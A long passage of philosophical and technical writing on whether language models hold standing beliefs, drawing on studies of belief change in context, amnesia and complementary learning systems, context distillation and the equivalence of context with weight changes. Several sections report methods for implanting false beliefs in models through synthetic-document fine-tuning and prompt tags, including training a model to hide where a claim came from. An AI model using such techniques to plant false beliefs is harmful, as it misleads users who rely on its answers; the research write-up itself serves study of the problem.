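Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can have occurrent beliefs without standing ones, and they base this on what it can learn within a conversation. In their example, a user tells GPT-3 the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi and then asks for Marie Curie's. Models often do better on such questions after a few examples. They also cite Xie and colleagues, who found that GPT-2 learned from examples much as an ideal reasoner updates probabilities on new evidence.

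The Curie example is weak because Einstein's nationality is not evidence against anything the model believed about Curie. It mainly indicates what kind of answer the user wants. The news report about Lyon is a better example because it conflicts with what the weights contain.

A more serious difficulty is that an occurrent belief seems too brief to revise. Suppose the model judged in its first answer that the capital of France is Paris. When the user then produces the news report, the activations at the earlier tokens stay as they were, and the model makes a new judgment rather than altering the old one. People's judgments are momentary too, and when a person changes her mind, she revises the belief that lasts from one judgment to the next. If a model revises anything in a conversation, it must be something equally lasting, such as its readiness to answer "Lyon" whenever the capital comes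 up. That readiness depends on the weights together with the text and the saved keys and values. So if the reply works, it suggests that models have standing beliefs that last as long as a conversation, which isn't what Goldstein and Levinstein said.

Someone who looks out of the window and sees rain can make a judgment that doesn't come from a standing belief. It is more doubtful that a thinker who had *only* judgments could believe anything. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, argues that "occurrent belief" is a misleading term. Corina is still a runner after she finishes her workout and stops running. Armando, who believes that New York City may not exist in 200 years, still believes it when he starts thinking about lunch. Believing is therefore like being a runner, which continues between runs. On this view, a model that has lost every trace of a judgment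 by the next token has judged something without believing it. Helton uses "belief" broadly enough to include judgments, so this disagreement is partly about what the word means.

Another question is whether a change counts as revision if it disappears when the conversation ends. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that people forget things too, and Helton's definition sets no minimum duration. The patient EP, for example, could form almost no new memories. Suppose someone had told him that his childhood home had been torn down. He might have accepted this and talked about it sensibly, then described the house a few minutes later as if it were still there. We wouldn't conclude that he had never believed the house was standing. Similarly, a model's failure to retain a correction doesn't prove that it had no belief to correct.

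But we also wouldn't say that EP's standing belief about the house had changed, since he would have gone on giving the old answer for the rest of his life. Likewise, whatever the weights hold about Paris has not changed. We can say that the model fully revised its belief only if we treat each conversation as a separate agent, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest we might. That agent believes the news report about Lyon from the time it reads it until the conversation ends. But they note elsewhere that such short-lived agents never build up a stable set of beliefs across conversations, as we would expect a genuine believer to do.

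### Ten rounds of debate, or one long book

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured how much a model's opinions change over a long session. They asked a question, gave the model a lengthy task, and asked the question again with everything from the task still in context.

They measured opinions in two ways. To measure stated belief, they had the model choose between a statement in favor of something and one against it. To measure behavior, they gave it a task to carry out with tools, where each choice of tool implied an opinion. Picking a vegan restaurant, for instance, implies support for veganism. Another model judged which side each choice supported.

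In one task, two models argued for ten rounds about moral dilemmas and about requests that might be unsafe to answer. Afterward, GPT-5 had changed its stated belief in 54.7% of cases. When the other model had no side to defend and tried to persuade GPT-5 with relevant facts, GPT-5 changed its stated belief in 72.7% of cases. In another task, models read up to 80,000 words by political writers and historical figures. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to political survey questions after reading texts from the opposing side.

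| Model and task | Stated belief changed | Behavior changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4, reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading | 13.0% | 25.6% |

The models' behavior changed along with their stated beliefs, so they weren't merely agreeing with the last speaker. But often only one of the two changed, sometimes the stated belief and sometimes the behavior. When one model tried to persuade another, stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds, while behavior kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

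The debate figures probably overstate how easily these models change their minds in ordinary use. For the safety questions, the researchers chose requests that one model accepted and the other refused, so every debate began with a disagreement. When models did their own web research, which left only short excerpts and summaries in their context, GPT-5 changed just 1.7% of its stated beliefs.

Geng and colleagues also tried to find out what in the texts caused the changes. They used a measure of semantic similarity to find the sentences most relevant to each survey question, and replaced them with a note that the content had been redacted. Grok 4 had changed its answer 90% of the time in a test with a selection of conservative texts and ten questions. It still did so 83% to 90% of the time when between 10 and 200 of the most relevant sentences were missing. The researchers acknowledge that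 the similarity measure may have missed some relevant arguments. But if the result is right, most of the change didn't come from the sentences about the question.

That matters for Helton's argument, which requires that people can revise their beliefs *in response to evidence*. If a model turns against gun control after reading a book with nearly everything about guns removed, the change is closer to the blow on the head than to the newspaper report. *BeliefShift* (2026), a test of how well AI agents follow changes in their users' opinions, similarly distinguishes revision, which new evidence causes, from drift, which comes from a model's own bias.

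### Changing a conclusion at the wrong time

It is hard to say how much a book should change someone's view of gun control, so *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeliefTrack, a test in which logic determines what the model should conclude at every step. In one of its two games, the model must work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. It sees examples labeled "yes" or "no", and after each one it must list all the rules that are still possible.

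Suppose there are three candidate rules: the numbers are in ascending order, their sum is over 10, or the largest is at most 5 more than the smallest. The model learns that 3, 8, 1 is a "no". This rules out the second candidate, since the sum is 12. Then it learns that −1, 7, 8 is a "yes", which rules out the third and leaves only ascending order. The model can now go wrong in three ways.

- **Failed Stay.** The next example, 4, 5, 6, is a "yes". This adds nothing new, but the model changes its list anyway.
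- **Failed Update.** A correction says that 3, 8, 1 was really a "yes". Ascending order is now impossible, and the sum rule, which the model had ruled out, is the only one left. The model fails to bring it back.
- **Failed Isolation.** Someone invokes their authority to insist on a different rule, without offering a new example, and the model gives in.

Xu and colleagues tested each case three times and counted it as a failure if the model went wrong in any of them. In this game Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, failed to stay in 47% of cases, to update in 60%, and to isolate in 83.7%. Failures became more common as the gap between the original evidence and its correction grew. Instructions for tracking the evidence helped little and sometimes made results worse. Larger models did better in a pilot study that included irrelevant remarks, but GPT-5.2 still made errors in 20% of cases and DeepSeek-V3.2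 in 31.9%.

Some of these errors may just be bad logic. A model that can't reliably check three numbers against a rule will give wrong lists even if it never loses track of what it concluded earlier. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions for which every option is correct, so a model only has to keep the same choice as the context grows.

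One finding is harder to explain by logic alone. Xu and colleagues stopped the game at various points and asked the model to rank all the candidate rules. Sometimes the model ranked a correct rule first even though it had left that rule off its list of possible rules. Its answers to two questions about the same evidence, asked at the same point, conflicted about what it had concluded.

These failures are a limited problem for Helton's argument, because it requires a capacity to revise, and even the small model updated correctly in a fair number of cases. But they make it risky to infer what a model believes from a single answer.

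### The same answer with different staying power

Early work often relied on single answers. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) treated a belief as updated when the model's output changed, and acknowledged that this ignores changes in the underlying probabilities. In *Same Answer, Different Future* (November 2026), Li, Wu and colleagues found that even the probabilities leave out something important.

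Their experiments used a coin that may be biased. Someone who starts with no idea of the bias, and then sees k heads in n tosses, should expect heads on the next toss with probability

(k + 1)/(n + 2).

Suppose one person has seen a coin land heads in 4 of 8 tosses, and another has seen 32 heads in 64. Both estimate a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. If they then see only 4 heads in 16 more tosses, the first person's estimate should fall to about 35%, but the second person's only to 45%, because the second had more evidence for the original estimate. The 50% estimate alone doesn't show how much evidence a person has.

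Li and colleagues measured this resistance as the number of new tosses that a belief is worth. They varied the share of heads in the old tosses and in m new ones, and fitted the formula

answer = c + a × (old share) + S × (new share).

The belief is then worth m × a/S tosses. For an ideal reasoner who has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so the belief is worth 16 × 64/16 = 64 tosses, which matches the number seen before the new ones. Li and colleagues call this number the belief's "weight", which is unrelated to the weights of a network.

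They then gave models the same 64 tosses in two forms. One prompt listed every result in order, and the other gave only the totals. The totals contain all the relevant information, so the two prompts should have produced the same belief. The researchers selected cases where a model's two estimates were within two percentage points of each other, then added the same 16 new tosses to both prompts.

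In five of the six models tested this way, the answers moved apart. Four models changed their estimate 1.6 to 2.2 times as much after seeing only the totals as after seeing the full list. A fifth, Qwen3.8-27B, changed its estimate 2.5 times as much after seeing the full list as after seeing only the totals. Across nine open models, 64 tosses counted as 20 to 53 tosses when shown as a list and as 9 to 151 when shown as totals. The largest model, with 397 billion weights, was no closer to 64 than the smallest, with 8 billion.

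The models did much better when they could reason in writing first. The three that Li and colleagues tested this way wrote down the old totals, added the new tosses and answered from the sum. The original 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67, whether they were given as a list or as totals. A model that miscounted still followed the number it had written. Of three leading commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also treated both forms as worth about 64 tosses, although Opus 5.5 always reasons before answering. With GPT-6 Sol, the totals produced only 55% to 73% as much resistance as the list.

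Li and colleagues think that a model answering directly estimates the answer from the text each time it is asked, without keeping a count of its evidence. They also think that how firmly it holds the answer depends on what it picks up from the text that time. To test this, they prevented later positions in Llama 3.1 8B from attending to the first 48 of 64 tosses. The model had already processed the other 16 with the first 48 in view, so much of any running estimate should have survived. But the old evidence kept only 34% of its influence on the answer and 29% of its resistance to new tosses.

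The researchers also changed the activations directly, so that a model answered as if it had seen more heads than the text contained. In two models with 8 billion weights, 16 new tosses removed most of the change, while an irrelevant passage of the same length about a town library left it in place. In Qwen3.8-27B, the change persisted about as well as a belief based on real tosses. This may be because most layers in that model carry forward a running state instead of attending to earlier tokens, but the researchers can't be sure because they tested only one such model.

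### Four ways to describe a changed answer

Suppose a model supports a ban on single-use plastics, one of the survey topics in the reading experiment, but says it opposes the ban after reading a long conservative book. We could call its opposition a new judgment that leaves its standing belief unchanged, a temporary standing belief, a supposition, or a state in between believing and not believing.

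Starting a new conversation won't help us choose among the four descriptions. The model will support the ban again, but all four predict that, because the weights are fixed and the context is empty. We need observations from the original conversation.

| Description | Asked again after a long, unrelated task | Choosing an environmental charity, with no mention of the ban | Shown strong new evidence for the ban |
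|---|---|---|---|
| New judgment over an unchanged standing belief | Supports the ban again | As willing as before to pick one that campaigns for the ban | Quickly supports the ban again |
| Temporary standing belief | Still opposes the ban | Less willing to pick one that campaigns for the ban | Becomes less opposed, by an amount that fits the evidence |
| Supposition | Opposes the ban only if the exercise is still going on | As willing as before, unless the choice is part of the exercise | Keeps the assumption until the exercise ends |
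| In-between state | Depends on how someone asks | Acts on the new opinion in some choices but not others | Some answers change and others don't |

The first description is trivially right about the weights. It also describes the whole conversation well for the two small models with altered activations, where a little evidence undid the new answer. It doesn't fit GPT-5 after its debates very well, because GPT-5's behavior, not just its words, had changed in about 40% of cases.

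Li and colleagues came close to testing for supposition. Some of their prompts told the model to assume that the coin had a particular chance of landing heads. A person who is only supposing something has no reason to drop it when evidence goes against it. When the researchers asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses, no model dropped the assumption in light of new tosses. But when they asked for the probability of heads on the next toss, which should give an equivalent answer, four models adjusted their answers to the new tosses, as if the stated chance were a fallible report rather than an assumption.

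It is also reasonable to guess that the models in the debates were supposing what they said rather than believing it, since the researchers asked each one to take a side. A model that changed its answer may still have been taking part in the exercise. Researchers could check this by telling the model that the debate is over and asking what it really thinks, preferably by giving it a decision to make.

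Schwitzgebel would probably suggest an in-between state. His main example is Juliet, a philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet an insightful comment surprises her more from a black student than from a white one, and her grading is biased in the same way. Whenever she considers the question, she judges that the races are equally intelligent, but that judgment hasn't changed the rest of what she does and feels.

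Philosophers disagree about what Juliet believes. Zimmerman thinks she believes in equality, Hunter thinks she doesn't, and Gertler suggests that she believes both that the races are equal and that they aren't. Schwitzgebel treats her as an in-between case, like Ben with the closed bridge. He compares her to a computer that is stable except after printing, and the sensible way to describe that computer is to say when it crashes.

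Rowbottom suggests that Juliet switches between the two beliefs. This is the most tempting proposal for language models, since we might also say that a model believes in the ban in one conversation and not in another. Schwitzgebel objects that this account doesn't cover the times when Juliet is thinking about neither belief, such as when she is mowing the lawn. The account has a similar problem with a model that has read the book but is in the middle of an unrelated task and hasn't yet been asked about plastics. Schwitzgebel would instead list the situations in which the model acts like an opponent of the ban and those in which it doesn't.

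The conflict between the small model's ranking of rules and its list of possible rules is good evidence of such a divided state, because both answers concerned the same case. The figures for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are only suggestive because they are averages, and we can't tell from them whether a model changed its stated opinion and its behavior on the same questions. Random variation between answers wouldn't be enough for an in-between state either, since Juliet's reactions are divided in a regular way that someone who knows her could predict.

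A temporary standing belief requires more than the relevant text remaining in the context window. *Operative Contexts*, a paper on memory in AI agents, distinguishes the information a system has stored from the information that guides its behavior. The list of 64 tosses guides the model's answers, but the model seems to work out its view of the coin again each time someone asks. If so, it has only what Robert Audi calls a disposition to believe.

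The case for a temporary standing belief is much stronger once the model has written "32 heads in 64 tosses" in its reasoning and goes on to use that figure. The conclusion is then stored in a form the model can return to, and it resists new evidence by roughly the right amount. The news report about Lyon is similar, since it states the conclusion and the model only has to look it up. An opinion that a model picked up from 80,000 words of political writing is more like the list of tosses, because the context may never state it. For such an opinion the in-between description seems safer, at least until someone checks whether the opinion guides the model's choices on the same questions where its stated answer changed.

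## How information passes from context into weights

Someone who spends an evening arguing about a ban on plastics will remember the argument the next day, and she may have changed her mind permanently. A language model can also give different answers after a long debate, but nothing from the debate lasts in its weights unless someone trains the model on it.

### The comparison with amnesia

People who work on language models often compare them to patients with anterograde amnesia, such as EP, who cannot form lasting new memories. Karpathy made the comparison in his talk *Software Is Changing (Again)* and recommended the films *Memento* and *50 First Dates*, in which characters keep losing their recent memories.

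*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) takes the comparison with amnesia further. A model has only its context window and what its feed-forward layers stored before training ended, much as a patient has only the immediate present and the time before the illness began. The paper describes two stages in which the brain makes a memory last, neither of which an ordinary deployed model has. In "online" consolidation, the brain stabilizes a fragile new memory soon after the experience. In "offline" consolidation, it replays recent patterns of activity, largely during sleep, which strengthens the memory and helps transfer it to the cortex. According to the paper, amnesia mainly affects the online stage, because new facts and events have to pass through the hippocampus.

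The comparison with amnesia is right about the main point, but people with amnesia can retain some new skills, and deployed models can't. Brenda Milner had Henry Molaison, a patient with amnesia, trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he had no memory of having done it before. A deployed model can get better at a task during a conversation, but the improvement doesn't carry over to the next one.

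The patients are worse off than models in other ways. Molaison could lose new information as soon as something distracted him, whereas a model can quote the first line of a novel after reading the last. Patients like him usually also lose some memories from the years before the damage, but the end of training doesn't erase anything a model has learned.

Amnesia is also an injury, while a model's weights stay fixed because its developer stopped training it. A developer could update the weights after every conversation, but then one user could teach the model a falsehood that it would repeat to everyone else. New learning might also damage what the model had already learned. The same damage can happen in the brain, and according to a well-known theory, this is why the brain has two memory systems.

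### A fast learner and a slow one

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a neural network one set of addition facts and then another. Learning the second set wiped out the first, because both depended on the same weights. Researchers call this catastrophic interference.

James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly built their 1995 theory of complementary learning systems around this problem. In one simulation, they taught a small network that had already learned about various birds, fish and plants about the penguin, a bird that swims and can't fly. The network learned quickly when they trained it on the penguin alone, but the training damaged what it knew about other animals. When they mixed the penguin in with the other examples, it learned more slowly and lost very little.

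A network that stores general knowledge in shared connections should therefore learn slowly, from a mixture of old and new examples. But an animal can't wait for dozens of encounters before it remembers where it saw a predator. According to the theory, the hippocampus stores each experience quickly, in patterns that overlap very little. It then replays these experiences to the cortex over days, months or years, and the cortex learns a little each time. If a person's hippocampus fails, they lose recent memories that the cortex hasn't yet learned but keep older ones.

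*Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings* (2026) notes that McClelland and colleagues' 1995 simulations of amnesia used a network for the cortex but not for the hippocampus. They imitated the hippocampus's contribution by choosing what to present to the cortical network. They first trained it fully on 20 random input-output pairs, then kept presenting those pairs while it learned 15 more.

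A model's weights are a fairly good match for the cortex in this theory, since they also pick up general patterns through many small changes. The context window resembles the hippocampus because it can take in a single episode at once without disturbing anything else. Models also draw inferences more flexibly from their context than from brief fine-tuning. But the hippocampus stores memories in its connections and can keep them for a long time, while a key-value cache usually disappears with the conversation. An ordinary model also has no process that replays the day's conversations to train the weights. Karpathy told Patel that people seem to do something like this when they sleep, and that language models have no equivalent.

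But the cortex can sometimes learn quickly. In 2007 Dorothy Tse and colleagues found that rats that had already learned where to find several flavors of food could learn the location of a new flavor in a single trial. Two days later, they could remember it without the hippocampus. McClelland later showed that networks like the one from 1995 can also learn quickly when new information fits what they have already learned.

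### Training a model on its own answers

The closest thing engineers have to replay is context distillation, which trains a model to answer without a prompt as it did with one. It uses two copies of the model. The first receives some text C, such as the news report about Lyon, followed by a question x. The second receives only the question. Training changes the second copy's weights to reduce

the sum over all answers y of p(y | C, x) × log [p(y | C, x) / q(y | x)],

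where p is the first copy's probability for an answer and q is the second's. The sum is zero when the two copies agree exactly.

Suppose that after reading the report, the first copy gives "Lyon" 90% and "Paris" 10%, while the second gives them 1% and 99%. With natural logarithms, the sum is about 3.8. If training raises the second copy's probability for "Lyon" to 50%, the sum falls to about 0.37. At 90%, the sum is zero, and the second copy answers as if it had read the report.

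Researchers at Anthropic used this method in 2021 to give a model a character. They wrote 14 example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, about 4,600 words in all, and trained the model to behave as if these conversations were always in its prompt.

Context distillation trains a model's response to a text into the weights, not the text itself. If the first copy had doubted the report and given "Lyon" only 30%, the second would have learned to give it 30% as well. This is similar to a person forgetting an article but remembering what she concluded from it. However, the method guarantees a match only on the questions used in training. If these are all about the name of the capital, the model may still tell a tourist to go to Paris to see the French parliament.

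### Twenty-four false facts

Another method is to write thousands of documents that treat a claim as true and train the model on them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply this makes a model believe the claim, using 24 false claims of four kinds.

- **Egregious:** gravity follows an inverse cube law.
- **Subtle:** Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.
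- **False events from before the model's training data ended:** the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022.
- **False events from after that date:** Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025.

For each claim, they wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true, and compared three ways of getting the claim into Llama 3.3 70B. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation, and used the most effective one. For direct editing of the weights, they split the description into single-sentence claims and used AlphaEdit, a newer technique related to the rank-one method. For synthetic document fine-tuning, they generated 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents, totaling about 20 million tokens, for about $80 per claim. They then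 trained the model on a mix of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The first tests measured generality, meaning whether the model used the claim without being asked about it directly. One false claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each answer fit the false claim or the truth. Prompted models and models trained on documents used the false claims widely, except for the egregious ones, while edited models mostly didn't. The effect of the documents also carried over to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

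The second set of tests measured robustness. The researchers told the model that it had just been "finetuned on something false" and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, and edited models also did badly. Models trained on documents usually held on to it and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. Longer reasoning made little difference. A Qwen model that reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens gave up the claim in at most 10% of cases, even when the researchers urged it to look for contradictions.

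Slocum and colleagues take this to suggest that prompting doesn't really change what a model believes. That is probably right about the weights, but the test is somewhat unfair to prompting. A prompted model has one text in favor of the claim and everything it learned in training against it. When someone points out contradictions, it may be reasonable for the model to give up the claim. Someone who has read a claim in 40,000 documents has more reason to hold on to it.

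The third part of the study examined internal representation. The researchers used 200 questions on ordinary topics to train probes that tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations, then tried the probes on the implanted claims. For both prompting and documents, the probes usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false, again with exceptions for egregious claims.

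A stricter test used a smaller Llama model in which the researchers had implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, along with 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained the probe to distinguish true statements from false ones on 59 of the 60 topics, including implanted falsehoods, and then used it to classify the remaining topic. The probe identified most of the false claims, however they had got into the model. The exceptions were plausible events that the model had learned from documents. The probe missed all the false events from after the end of the model's original training data and three of the five from before it.

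A probe may be able to pick out a false claim even if the model believes it. One such probe relied partly on features for hypothetical situations, which suggests a difference in attitude. But it also relied on features for how normal a text was, and the synthetic documents used words of surprise unusually often, so the probe could have been detecting their style.

Models accepted new claims most fully when the claims fit what they already knew, much like Tse's rats. The probability that the original model gave a false claim in a multiple-choice question accounted for about 60% of the variation in most measures of how well the claim took hold. Plausible claims generally took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, while more documents helped egregious ones take hold. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but recognized it as false when asked to criticize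 a text that stated it, which Schwitzgebel would call in-between believing.

### Learning without weighing the evidence

In a further experiment, some documents began with a statement that they were false and had been put in the training data to make a model believe something untrue. These statements weakened the model's belief in the egregious claims but made almost no difference to its belief in the others. The model easily recognized such a document as untrustworthy when asked about it, but training on it still changed what the model said later. Attributing the claims to famous institutions instead of invented ones made no difference.

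This makes it doubtful that the model revised its beliefs in Helton's sense, which requires a response to evidence. Training makes the words of a document more probable, whether or not the model would have found the document convincing. People, too, tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have heard it before, and a warning reduces the effect without removing it. But they can also decide that an article is nonsense and remember it only that way.

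Models could do something similar in one condition. The researchers trained a model on chats that included an instruction to pretend a false claim was true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claim. It had apparently learned to pretend when told to, without changing its ordinary answers.

A model trained on documents might also just be pretending to believe them. When Slocum and colleagues told a model without this training to pretend, it did well on direct questions but dropped the claim when asked to examine its own reasoning, unlike the models trained on documents. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a LessWrong post, objects that current tests can't distinguish a model that believes something from one playing the role of a believer. Testing with harmful claims might help, since a model might refuse to play along with those,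 but the post concludes that even this isn't fully reliable. A role that a model plays in every conversation, in several languages and under cross-examination is hard to distinguish from a belief, and a dispositionalist would say there is no difference.

An implanted belief can also be too active. When the researchers left out the web pages and other precautions, models brought up the new claim where it didn't belong. One model that had learned a false story about the ALS drug Relyvrio mentioned the drug when asked how regulators evaluate treatments for rare neurological diseases. Most of a person's standing beliefs stay inactive until they are relevant. The precautions largely fixed the problem, so it seems to come from narrow training rather than from storing facts in weights.

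Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to combine the two approaches. They trained a small Qwen model on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document preceded by a tag containing its claim. Then they gave the model a tag with a claim it had never seen, for example that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and asked for the elevation of Canada's capital. They counted an answer as a success only if the model used the claim without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the success rate was 9% before this training, 65% after training on 100 claims, and 86% after training on 10,000.

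When the tag contained a false claim rather than a true one, words such as "false" and "wrong" were much more active inside the original model, but no more active inside the trained model. However, the trained model backed down more easily in an argument than models trained on documents about a single claim did. A further round of training rewarded it for not mentioning the tag, and Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that this may have taught it to omit the source but not to believe the claim more deeply.

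Training gave this model's weights a disposition to accept whatever appears in the tag, but the claim about New York never entered them. Otto trusts his notebook in much the same way, so in this case a standing belief could plausibly be in the context. Whether a model believes its context or merely reads it therefore depends partly on its weights.

### Forgetting and practice

Later training can damage a fact in a model's weights, though the fact doesn't fade with time alone. *ForgetBench*, released in July 2026, measures this damage by making up to 500 edits in a row and retesting the earlier ones after every ten. In the simpler of its two tests, each edit gives an invented person a new age. AlphaEdit, the editing method that Slocum and colleagues used, retained facts best in most of the models. The half-life in the table is the number of later edits it took to halve accuracy.

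| Model | Correct on earlier edits | Change when the question was reworded | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.5% | −5.3 points | 39 edits |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.3% | −16.1 points | 236 edits |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.5% | −55.9 points | 452 edits |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 97.9% | −93.0 points | More than 500 edits |

The DeepSeek model could reproduce nearly everything, but only if the question used the original wording. People tend to remember meaning better than wording. In a 1967 experiment by Jacqueline Sachs, listeners soon forgot how a sentence was phrased but still noticed if its meaning had changed. Even if an answer persists for a long time, it is a poor candidate for a belief when it depends this heavily on the wording.

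The models also didn't forget the way people do. Hermann Ebbinghaus found in the 1880s that memory falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Some edited models lost almost everything at once, while others lost nothing over 500 edits. On multiple-choice questions about who had interacted with whom in a simulated social network, accuracy sometimes rose as the edits got older. These results come from models with 7 or 8 billion weights and from direct editing, which also did badly in the tests of belief depth. We can't infer from them how quickly a model forgets what it learned from thousands of varied documents.

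Skills can also move into the weights through practice. In *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) trained several models on programming questions, school mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely, and they judged success only by the final answer. At first the models wrote longer reasoning without doing any better. Then their answers improved, the length of the reasoning peaked, and finally it shrank while accuracy stayed high. After training, the models did about as well without written reasoning as with it.

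Singh and colleagues compare this to a learner who first has to think about every step of a skill and later performs it automatically. They treat written reasoning as working memory and what the model retains without it as long-term memory. This is one of the better parallels between human and model memory, because the model's own successful reasoning helps change its weights, just as people can make something automatic by working it out repeatedly.

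But shorter reasoning doesn't prove that a model has absorbed the steps it used to write, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. Two of their three sets of tasks used multiple-choice questions, where a model might have learned shortcuts. Once the reasoning began to shrink, the models also rapidly got worse at the kinds of task they weren't practicing. A person who practices arithmetic doesn't usually lose common sense, and the theory of complementary learning systems would explain this by the cortex rehearsing old material along with the new. These models practiced only one kind of task at a time.

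### A changed input or a changed weight

For any single input, context has the same effect on a layer as a particular change in that layer's weights would, even though context changes a model's activations and training changes its weights.

Let a be the vector that attention would pass to a feed-forward layer without some piece of context, and let d be what the context adds to it. The layer begins by multiplying its input by a table of weights, W. With the context, the result is

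W(a + d) = Wa + Wd.

To get this result from a alone, we need a change to the table, M, such that Ma = Wd. One that works is

M = W d aᵀ / |a|².

Here aᵀ is a written as a row, and d aᵀ is a table in which each entry is one number from d times one number from a. |a|² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in a, which is also what aᵀa equals. So Ma = W d (aᵀa) / |a|² = Wd, and therefore

W(a + d) = (W + W d aᵀ / |a|²) a,

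as long as a is not zero.

Suppose W leaves the first number of a vector alone and doubles the second, so its rows are (1, 0) and (0, 2). Let a be (1, 0) and d be (0, 1). On the left side, a + d is (1, 1), and W turns it into (1, 2). On the right side, Wd is (0, 2) and |a|² is 1, so the change M has rows (0, 0) and (2, 0). Adding M to W gives rows (1, 0) and (2, 2), and multiplying the result by a also gives (1, 2), so someone who saw only the output couldn't tell whether the input or the weights had changed.

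Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning without training* that this is the smallest change to W with the required effect, measured by the sum of its squared entries. The change is also rank-one, like the edits Meng and colleagues made to alter where a model located the Space Needle. *Learning without training* also extends the result to a stack of layers and confirms it in a ten-layer transformer, where the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) also covers every position in the text and more realistic transformer blocks.

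From this, Dherin and colleagues infer that when a model learns from examples in its prompt, each example acts like a small fine-tuning update to the weights. In their experiments with simple mathematical functions, the equivalent changes pointed in much the same direction as the changes from real fine-tuning on the same examples, and reduced errors at a similar rate. They call the changes "implicit" because the stored weights stay the same.

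However, the identity alone is not evidence of learning, because it holds for random weights and for any text, even nonsense. It would also hold for a shop scale that doubles every weight. If the shopkeeper's thumb adds one pound to three pounds of apples, the scale reads eight, just as it would without the thumb if it multiplied by 2⅔ instead. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that any series of additions to the weights can be written as a series of training steps, so their evidence that something like learning takes place has to come from the experiments and from special cases.

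The equivalent change is also different for each input. Suppose we save the altered table from the example and use it on a new input, (0, 1). If the context again adds (0, 1), the correct result is W times (0, 2), which is (0, 4). The altered table gives (0, 2), the same as the original W without any context, so the saved change has no effect on this input. An ordinary transformer never saves any of these changes.

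A standing belief should be available for many questions, so a change that fits only one input can't be a standing belief. Dherin and colleagues also tried to find a single change, which they call a "thought patch", that would work for many inputs. They calculated a separate change for each of up to 100 inputs, then looked for the single change that best matched them all. With enough inputs, the patch also worked fairly well on new ones, though only in a single-layer model trained on a simple mathematical task. Saving such a patch would be a form of context distillation, since it would replace a text with a lasting change that has roughly the same effect.

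Some networks have weights that change during use. In 1987 Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut proposed giving each connection two weights, a slow one for long-term knowledge and a fast one that changes quickly and decays toward zero. They taught a network a set of associations, then let further learning blur them. Rehearsing a few of the old associations restored the whole set, because the fast weights temporarily canceled the damage to the slow ones. Unlike the implicit changes in a transformer, fast weights last for a while and affect later inputs.

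One type of attention works in much the same way. Linear attention leaves out the softmax step, so each earlier token contributes its value v in proportion to the match between its key k and the current query q. The total is

(k₁ · q) v₁ + (k₂ · q) v₂ + … = (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …) q.

The table in parentheses on the right doesn't depend on the query, so the model can keep this one table instead of a growing cache and add to it whenever it reads a token. The table multiplies each new query just as a table of weights would, but it holds what the model has read in this conversation. One could equally well call its entries saved activations or fast weights.

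Behrouz and colleagues distinguish the parts of a model by how often they update. In their terms, the attention part of an ordinary transformer updates with every token and the feed-forward part never updates after training, with nothing in between. They built a model called Hope with several feed-forward parts that update at different rates. The parts that update more often adapt faster but forget sooner. They report promising results on learning a new language and on answering questions about new texts. In such a model, information could pass gradually from parts that change every few words to parts that hardly change, with no single point at which it moved from the context into the weights.
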